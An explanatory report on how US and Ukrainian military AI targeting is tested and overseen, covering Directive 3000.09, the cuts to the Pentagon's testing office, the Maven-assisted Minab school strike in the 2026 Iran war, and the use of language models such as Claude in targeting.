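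Ukraine could already require a regular check of how often its drones hit the wrong target. The ministry could draw 1,000 of a month's confirmed hits at random and have analysts from outside the drone forces and Brave1 establish what each target was. If 1% of hits were on the wrong target, the sample would estimate that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Even a rate of one in a thousand would mean about 257 such hits in October. Pilots steer most of these drones by hand, so the analysts would have to count AI-guided strikes separately, using the drone types recorded in Mission Control.

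## Changes to testing rules and oversight offices since 2023

Ukraine's government chose not to regulate military AI, but the United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Department of Defense's current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests before troops receive such weapons, but mostly leaves out decision-support software such as Project Maven's. Since 2025, the Trump administration has cut back the office that oversees weapons testing and ordered a rewrite of the directive.

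### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A Ukrainian drone that dives at a truck its pilot has locked on to is therefore semi-autonomous. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not, so a drone sent to look for tanks in general is autonomous.

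Both kinds of weapon must go through developmental and operational tests in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. This applies however the department buys the weapon, even if it is a rushed prototype. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. If developers later change the weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its operating environment that call for new tests. On paper, these rules address frequent retraining and distribution shift.

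The directive sets no maximum error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Unless officials set a maximum error rate for each weapon before its test, it is hard to say that any weapon has failed. A single rate for all weapons would make little sense, since an error over open sea usually does less harm than one in a city.

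The definition of an unintended attack is also narrow. It covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. At Barisha in 2019, the American commander meant to hit the vehicle that Maven had detected but, if the survivor's account is true, was wrong about who was in it. The definition fits this kind of mistake less well than it fits a drone that veers towards the wrong truck.

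### The senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

At the first review, the officials check that the design lets people exercise judgement over the use of force, accounts for risks to non-targets and comes with a test plan. Lawyers must have finished a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the officials need results from realistic tests, a finished legal review, trained operators and a way to monitor the weapon in service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, setting or expected countermeasures can require repeating the whole process.

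Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment, as long as an operator supervises them and can step in. The Patriot would probably qualify for this exemption when it fires automatically under supervision, but it would still need the tests.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the section on testing, so a war does not by itself exempt the department from testing a weapon. The Department of Defense's definition of fielding leaves some room for argument, though. It includes making a weapon available for operational use, even as a prototype, but excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments". An officer could call a combat mission an experiment and claim that it needed no review. That reading would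 be strained, since an attack on a real enemy is operational use by any ordinary meaning.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, some department leaders misunderstood the earlier version of the policy and treated the review as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all. Lawfare described the 2023 update as mainly meant to clarify the policy.

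### Why decision-support software falls outside

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System suggests targets and passes on orders, but a separate weapon carries out the strike.

Under the directive, the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon include identifying targets, pointing them out to operators and ranking them. The directive requires tests of a recognition model if a manufacturer installs it in an armed drone, but apparently not if the same model runs on a computer at headquarters and sends coordinates to a drone.

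The distinction makes sense if a person properly examines each recommendation before anyone fires. But officers have described approving the output of both Maven and Lavender almost automatically. In such cases the software largely determines who gets attacked, whether or not it counts as part of a weapon.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but a kill chain also includes radios, maps and databases, and testing all of them as weapons would be slow and mostly pointless. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes specific people or objects to attack. It would include the part of Maven that draws boxes around possible targets, but not the map underneath.

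Maven is subject to some testing rules, because the 2024 manual on operational testing covers AI-enabled systems in general. But the Pentagon's operational testing office, which issued the manual, lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not seem to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

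An annual review is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but the first rewrite might remove important safeguards. A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against any revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He argued partly from American military interests. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country could close its bases or airspace to US forces, and an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon to bring this about.

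Gallego also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. The 2023 version does little to prevent this because it does not treat such systems as weapons.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. Congress may also act on its own, since a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

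### Cuts to the operational testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over the testing of weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run the tests and write the first evaluations. DOT&E approves their test plans, writes its own assessment and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Its director is meant to be independent of the people who want to buy a weapon.

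On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). All other staff received notice within seven days. He also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave, ended its contractor support and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to run it.

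Published figures for the size of the cut vary because people counted different things.

| What was counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, civilian and military | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 | 35% |

The staff figures come from Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the number of civilians at 82, so many of the 126 authorised posts were probably vacant. The last two rows come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, as cited in a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026). There were about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cut and nearly six afterwards.

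Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $3 million for each of the 96 civilian posts being eliminated, so most of the saving would have to come from contractors and other spending.

He has not published the review. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites several unnamed sources who said another motive was the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's $175 billion missile defence project.

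Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, said the cut would "gut" the office. But a former senior defence official told Defense One that the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services still had large testing organisations of their own. The official would have been more worried by a change in the testing standards.

The services have the test ranges and the engineers, but they also want the weapons. After the US Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, for instance, the request to release it was made with little regard for the problems with crews and training. An outside office can't force a service to fix such problems, but it can make sure Congress hears about them.

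### What the auditors found

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The faults might exist with or without the office, but if nobody records them, troops will first learn of them in combat.

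The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that had supported the testing office under contract, managed the department's central collection of raw test data. According to Senator Warren's office, the testing office's staff lost access to this collection for roughly two months. They also had trouble getting into the secure rooms where they do classified work.

The cut may have the greatest effect on weapons that the department buys through its fast track for prototypes, the "middle tier of acquisition". The law does not explicitly put these projects under the office's authority, and Hegseth told the office to drop whatever the law did not require, which gave it a reason to ignore them. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such projects. GAO also found that the services may be using the fast track to avoid operational tests. New AI products could easily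 end up on the fast track because developers change them so quickly.

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should add the fast-track projects to the oversight office's mandate. Congress had also given the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office had not reported by May 2026.

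DOT&E used to publish an unclassified report every year. Its *Executive Summary* for 2024 listed the manual on testing AI-enabled systems among the documents DOT&E was about to issue. Quade signed the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. According to Senator Warren's office, the department had removed all the unclassified annual reports from DOT&E's website by 31 July 2026. The letter demanded that the department restore them, on the grounds that Congress had always meant the public to see them.

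An independent evaluation of Maven would naturally belong in such reports. The best-known accuracy figures for the system still come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, although the department presumably has much better ones from the outside company that tested it during the Army's exercises.

### The January 2026 AI strategy and Maven's permanent status

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for experiments with leading commercial models across the department. He ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to using AI and listed test and evaluation requirements as a possible barrier. He also wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, which don't always behave as their users intend. The order also required companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Arms Control Today reports.

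Whether Hegseth is right about the risks depends on what the software does. A clerk can correct a program's mistakes in a supply request the next day, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike. Judging the risks of a targeting tool also requires comparing its error rate with that of whatever people use now. If officials remove the tests as a barrier to deployment, they lose the means of finding out whether deploying sooner is safer.

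In March 2026 the department decided to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, a permanent programme with steadier funding and a more settled place in planning. The change does not make Maven a weapon, so the tests in Directive 3000.09 still would not apply to it.

DOT&E provides independent oversight of the largest acquisition programmes and any others it designates. If Maven is on its list, the office can examine the test plan, hold the developers to the 2024 manual and write its own assessment. Otherwise, the people responsible for Maven mostly judge it themselves. The question of who assesses Maven comes up again with every new version of the software.

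### The civilian harm programme

In August 2022, a year after a US drone strike killed civilians in Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan placed specialists in military commands to advise on operations and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study incidents of civilian harm and share the lessons.

Commands were supposed to assess reports of civilian harm, including those from journalists and aid groups, in a standard way and keep the results in a common system. The centre could then look for patterns across many strikes and recommend changes in training, planning or targeting. For instance, if assessments showed that analysts kept mistaking farm lorries for military ones, the next unit could learn this before it deployed.

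The programme mattered for AI because it looked for errors that combat records usually omit, such as hits on the wrong vehicle. With enough careful assessments, and a record of which strikes had used Maven, the department could have estimated how often the software contributed to attacks on the wrong people. But commands still assessed their own strikes, and such assessments can miss many civilian deaths. US Africa Command has acknowledged only a small share of the civilian deaths that Airwars counts in Somalia.

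Although Congress had written the centre into law, the department dismantled most of the programme in 2025, before the 2026 war with Iran, in which a strike hit a school in Minab. In his June letter, Gallego asked what staff the department had assigned to the risks to civilians from autonomous weapons and decision-support tools. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on such weapons, had anyone assigned specifically to those risks.

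### The administration's case

Trump's memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept good technology from the troops. It says rivals already use military AI with little regard for human oversight, so delay would give them an advantage. The White House also argues that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Hegseth makes a similar argument about the testing office, saying that layers of review hold back weapons that would protect American soldiers.

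Some of the criticism of the testing rules is fair. They were slow to adapt to software, and GAO also criticized them in December 2025. It made 13 recommendations, including that the department bring testers in earlier and test in repeated short rounds with continual feedback from users. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office reported that the department had not carried out any of them by August 2026. GAO's approach would speed up development by doing more testing at the start, not by reducing the number of people who check the results.

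The memorandum also calls for "rigorous" testing and for AI that remains reliable outside its intended conditions. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, for publication "where appropriate". It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A shared range with labelled data could make tests faster and better. But someone independent would still have to examine the results, and DOT&E now has 30 civilian posts for all the weapons it oversees.

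### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have also been negotiating international rules in Geneva, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

The parties had already endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. One calls for risk assessments and safeguards during the design, development, testing and deployment of new weapons. The principles are not binding and set no minimum amount of testing or maximum error rate.

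The group's drafts concern weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. An agreement based on them could cover a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself, but not Lavender or the Maven Smart System, because a person approves each strike. The American definition is similar and has the same gap.

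## AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war and the Minab school strike

The United States used the Maven Smart System in a major air war against Iran that it began with Israel on 28 February 2026. That morning, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 people, most of them children, according to a count by the local prosecutor reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site for attack, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

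### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 by early April. The White House claimed all were legitimate military targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that news media showed destroyed civilian facilities, which led critics to blame overreliance on AI.

A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. That is the rate of the strikes, though it is sometimes mistaken for the time people had to review each target. Many of the targets were buildings that the military had chosen long before. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, explains that Central Command keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers also work in parallel.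 If 50 analysts spent a 12-hour shift rechecking 1,000 targets, each target would get 36 minutes. With ten analysts, it would get about seven. The number of reviewers is not public.

The reviewers were probably still short of time. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. The order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. Erfan (2026), summarising Bloomberg's investigation for a partisan newsletter, writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that staff had drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. With Maven they built and vetted proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours. After the first day, the campaign averaged more than 300 targets a day for about five weeks, and a growing share of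 these were presumably new.

According to Albergotti's sources, people normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite pictures from different dates. The sources also described an optional step, target vetting, which tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report, quotes a former senior intelligence official who considered it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the optional vetting.

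At this scale, even a very good target list contains mistakes. If each target has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a list of 1,000 has one wrong target on average and a 63% chance of at least one. A list of 13,000 has 13 on average. Nobody has published a check of the other targets, so Minab raises the number of known errors by one, but the error rate remains unknown.

### How a school stayed on the target list

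The school's site was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy base, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, Erfan writes.

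The military's target database, MIDB, still listed the building as a naval facility. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on staff typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, and some of the target data US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Similarly, tests had revealed the Patriot's misclassification problem before its errors in 2003.

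In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence had gone up and a year after the playground was visible in satellite images. Even imagery that old should have revealed a school. Either nobody looked at it closely or the reviewers trusted the label over what the imagery showed.

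The military also had warnings that its data was old. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) recounts that three sources told CNN senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Two sources told CNN that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, July 2026, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

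The alert appeared on hundreds of entries, so it did not single out any of them, and the analysts could not update everything in time. But the commanders could have postponed strikes on buildings with old entries, because a building, unlike a mobile missile launcher, is usually still there a week later.

The officials who prepared the target packages then apparently used the outdated entry, two sources told Reuters (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that this showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. According to Bloomberg's sources, the site was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day. No specialist in civilian harm looked at it. The Pentagon had dismantled most of its civilian harm programme by then, and Erfan writes that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one.

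American and Israeli air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International UK. The provincial governor said missiles hit the school an hour later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there. A UN fact-finding mission found that two missiles struck the building a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) relays these findings and a count of seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base.

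The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The missiles therefore worked as designed, and an armed force that measured only its hit rate would count both as hits.

### How many people died

| Deaths | Whose count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 150 pupils | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, by March | Reuters |
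| At least 175 | Iranian authorities, by March | Human Rights Watch |
| 182 (168 children and 14 adults) | Iranian state media | Cohen |
| 168, most of them children | Iranian state media | Associated Press |
| 157, including 123 children | UN mission, September | EconoTimes |
| 156, including 120 pupils | Minab prosecutor, final count | Crust News |

The two figures from state media probably have the same origin. CNN treats 168 as the number of children and the Associated Press treats it as the total, so one of them may have misread it.

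The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, listing 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. It nearly matches the UN mission's figure. The mission counted at least 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in another town, which leaves 156 for Minab. The prosecutor's list of pupils includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although many news reports called the site a girls' school.

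These counts still depend largely on Iranian authorities. The UN mission could not enter the country, and Amnesty could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families because Iran had shut down the internet. The best estimate of the total seems to be about 156.

### Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts of AI's part

Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, when many critics were already blaming AI. His sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that people would have selected in advance. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had even found it in Iranian business listings.

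Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people familiar with "aspects" of the campaign. Much of his article describes what would normally have happened to such a target, using words such as "likely" and "would have". It is good evidence of how the system works in general, but weaker evidence of what officers did with this target in February. He also wrote it before CNN reported the bypassed warnings.

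Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Some people at Central Command put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Some reportedly expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.

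These sources were closer to the investigation, so their account deserves more weight. But they were anonymous too, and outsiders cannot check their statements against the document. Officials may also find it easier to criticise software than to criticise the commanders who approved the strike.

Palantir told Bloomberg that other people were responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. If the company had never offered a check for old data, the software worked as promised and some of its users expected more. Training or a realistic operational test should have exposed this misunderstanding before the war. A tester could have put an outdated entry into an exercise and checked whether anyone questioned it.

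Although their headlines differ, the two accounts agree that people failed to keep the database up to date. Bloomberg's sources add that people relaxed their own checks because they trusted Maven. This is a form of automation bias, in which the users took the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the target-development platform displayed alerts about old data, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to flag the problem. The alerts may have come from a different program, or they may have indicated only that an entry was old, not that it contained errors. CNN's sources also say that senior commanders chose to go ahead, in which case another warning from Maven might not have stopped them either.

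It is also unclear what "recommended" means here. Maven may have done little more than pull an existing entry from the database and rank it, in which case the school could have been on the first day's list without any AI. The strongest argument against Maven is that it let a small staff prepare so many targets so quickly that nobody spent enough time on this one. To test this, investigators would need to compare the time staff spent per target with and without Maven, but the Pentagon has published neither figure.

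### Whether a more accurate model would have prevented the strike

After the strike, Air Force Times cited Maven's accuracy figures from 2024. Those figures measure how well software recognises objects such as tanks in images, but the school entered the target list through a written record, so they have little bearing on Minab. Even a model that recognised every tank and building perfectly would have confirmed only that there was a building at those coordinates.

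Other software might have helped by comparing the pictures from 2013 with recent ones and detecting the fence, the new entrance and the playground. According to Albergotti, the military already had computer vision that could do this, but reviewers normally asked for it only if they had noticed an anomaly themselves. He found no evidence either way on whether anyone had asked for it here. Running the comparison on every fixed target would remove the need for a reviewer to notice an anomaly first.

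A simpler check would compare each target with public maps, an idea that experts raised with the Los Angeles Times. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains five civilian sites, and a program catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 995. It would flag about 54 targets, of which four or five, or about 8%, would be civilian. That rate is acceptable for a program that picks targets for a second look, though it would be terrible for one that proposes what to bomb. If each second look takes half an hour, ten analysts can finish in less than three hours.

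Neither program would have been enough if commanders had also ignored its warnings. Holding back any flagged target until a named person had cleared it would help. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. He also described targeting as a "moribund" career field. As early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work, so some of the weakness predates both the war and the staff cuts of 2025.

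### Human approval

US officials have insisted throughout that people make the decisions. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders authorise each strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Asked about Minab in March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "we never target civilians". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final call at Minab, but this was his own assessment because the investigation was still secret.

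They are probably right, since nobody has produced evidence that Maven ordered or launched the attack. But this does not show how much control the commanders had.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions, according to the Military Times article *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Minab strike supports their concern, though speed was only part of the problem there. An officer who saw a database entry for a naval facility, a set of coordinates and a recommendation from Maven would have had little reason to refuse, and a second officer reviewing the same record would have had no more.

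An extra reviewer helps catch wrong targets only if they have a recent image or another independent source. If two reviewers work from separate information and each misses half of all wrong targets, together they miss a quarter. If both rely on the same outdated entry, they can approve the same wrong target every time, and adding more reviewers who read that entry doesn't help. The Israeli staff who checked Lavender's output may have had the same problem.

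At Minab, the warnings apparently gave some of the commanders independent information. If CNN's sources are right, those commanders had the power to stop but chose speed, so human control failed even though they had it in a strong sense. Better software or more time to review the target would not necessarily have changed their priorities.

### The American inquiries

According to CNN's sources, the first two stages of the battle damage assessment took less than a week. Those stages established that the United States had hit the school and pointed to outdated intelligence as a cause. Yet President Trump publicly blamed Iran. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

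A third stage of assessment normally follows any notable strike. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage. One of CNN's sources thought that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Hegseth and the White House were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official gave a different reason, saying that a formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources said they could have.

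The formal investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike. The general submitted a report in April. On 19 May Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an official told CNN that the delay came from the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

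That is a fair reason to take more time over the final report, but it doesn't explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. CNN's sources said this material could have helped commanders who were still striking Iran avoid the same mistake. The main benefit people claim for combat as a test is quick learning, but here the command kept the lessons from most of the people who could have used them.

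Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the document until after the midterm elections of 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. Jason Crow, a Democratic representative, then asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the document by early December.

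The undisclosed facts include who approved the target, whether anyone ordered the optional vetting, what Maven displayed about the site, and how many other entries carried the same alert. The number of other entries matters most for judging the whole campaign, because if a thousand other targets had equally old entries, the school may not have been the only mistake.

### The UN mission's findings

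In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted with "recklessness" and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission called the school clearly identifiable and urged the United States to compensate the victims, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026).

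The mission reached the same finding about a strike that hit a sports hall and homes in Lamerd the same day, killing 22 people. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike, and there is no public evidence that AI was involved.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the findings are not binding. In a statement carried in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that investigators had interviewed 73 witnesses and used satellite imagery, video, photographs and 75 documents from the Iranian government. Only part of this evidence concerned Minab, because the mission also investigated Iran's killing of protesters.

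The evidence about what hit the school is strong. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and the damage fits two aimed hits. The evidence about why the school was hit is weaker. The mission cites civil society organisations that considered verification failures the most likely explanation, though they presumably could not see Central Command's records. The mission's finding of recklessness is consistent with the warnings CNN described, but the American investigation could confirm or weaken it.

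The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. Neither disputed a specific fact about Minab in the replies quoted by the Associated Press.

### What Central Command changed

Since the strike, Central Command has required staff to do more to review and update planned targets before a commander authorises an attack. Staff also use more open-source intelligence, such as public information about who occupies a building.

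Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. According to The Yeshiva World, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir says the new functions also flag mistakes "that human review missed". Some staff had wrongly believed that the software already provided this check.

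Combat experience led to a safety improvement within about seven months, but the military could have found this fault without a war. It knew its database was out of date, and an analyst had spotted the change at Minab seven years earlier. Public maps show schools near military bases all over the world, so testers could have put a few hundred of them on a mock target list, mislabeled as barracks, and counted how many the staff and software caught.

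The same test would show whether the new version works. Catching all of about 300 such sites would be good evidence that it rarely misses one. Neither Central Command nor Palantir has published a catch rate, a false alarm rate or the number of targets the new checks removed. The public knows about the changes mainly from officials and the company, who have an interest in showing that they fixed the problem.

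The changes may also lead people to look even less carefully at targets that Maven leaves unflagged. Before Minab, some people trusted it to detect old data even though it could not, and now that it sometimes can, they have a better reason to trust it. Central Command could guard against this risk by having analysts fully recheck a random sample of unflagged targets.

Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence database, so an analyst has to repeat any correction made in Maven there. If nobody does, the next user of the database gets the same wrong entry, possibly in a program without Maven's new checks. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors.

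## Language models in military targeting

The Minab school was on a target list because of an outdated written record. The Maven Smart System uses a large language model, a type of AI that works mostly with written records. Such a model is trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and with further training it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Maven's language model has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Nobody has published an error rate for Claude's work in Maven.

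### From detections to a draft plan

Maven's image-recognition software marks vehicles and buildings in pictures, and the language model helps staff interpret the results. Unpublished Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe several tools. In Maven Threads, users upload documents and ask for an analysis. Maven Agent Studio offers assistants that can draw on the organisation's own information. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building functions that use a language model. Another feature searches a library of policies to help staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies.

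In 2023 Palantir demonstrated planned features of an AI assistant. An analyst asked the assistant about battlefield conditions, and it supplied information and proposed courses of action. The analyst then used the same screen to act on parts of the plan. In March 2026 Palantir showed an assistant answering questions about objects that another AI system had detected.

Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. For example, a model might find that the same kind of truck visits a warehouse every third night. An anonymous official at the agency told her that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both numbers measure speed, and if the same reviewers receive five times as many drafts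 a day, they have a fifth of the time for each.

### What is known about Claude's use in Iran

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in July 2025. Claude's use in the Iran war is less well documented. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also says that Central Command used Claude, through Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" but named none, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

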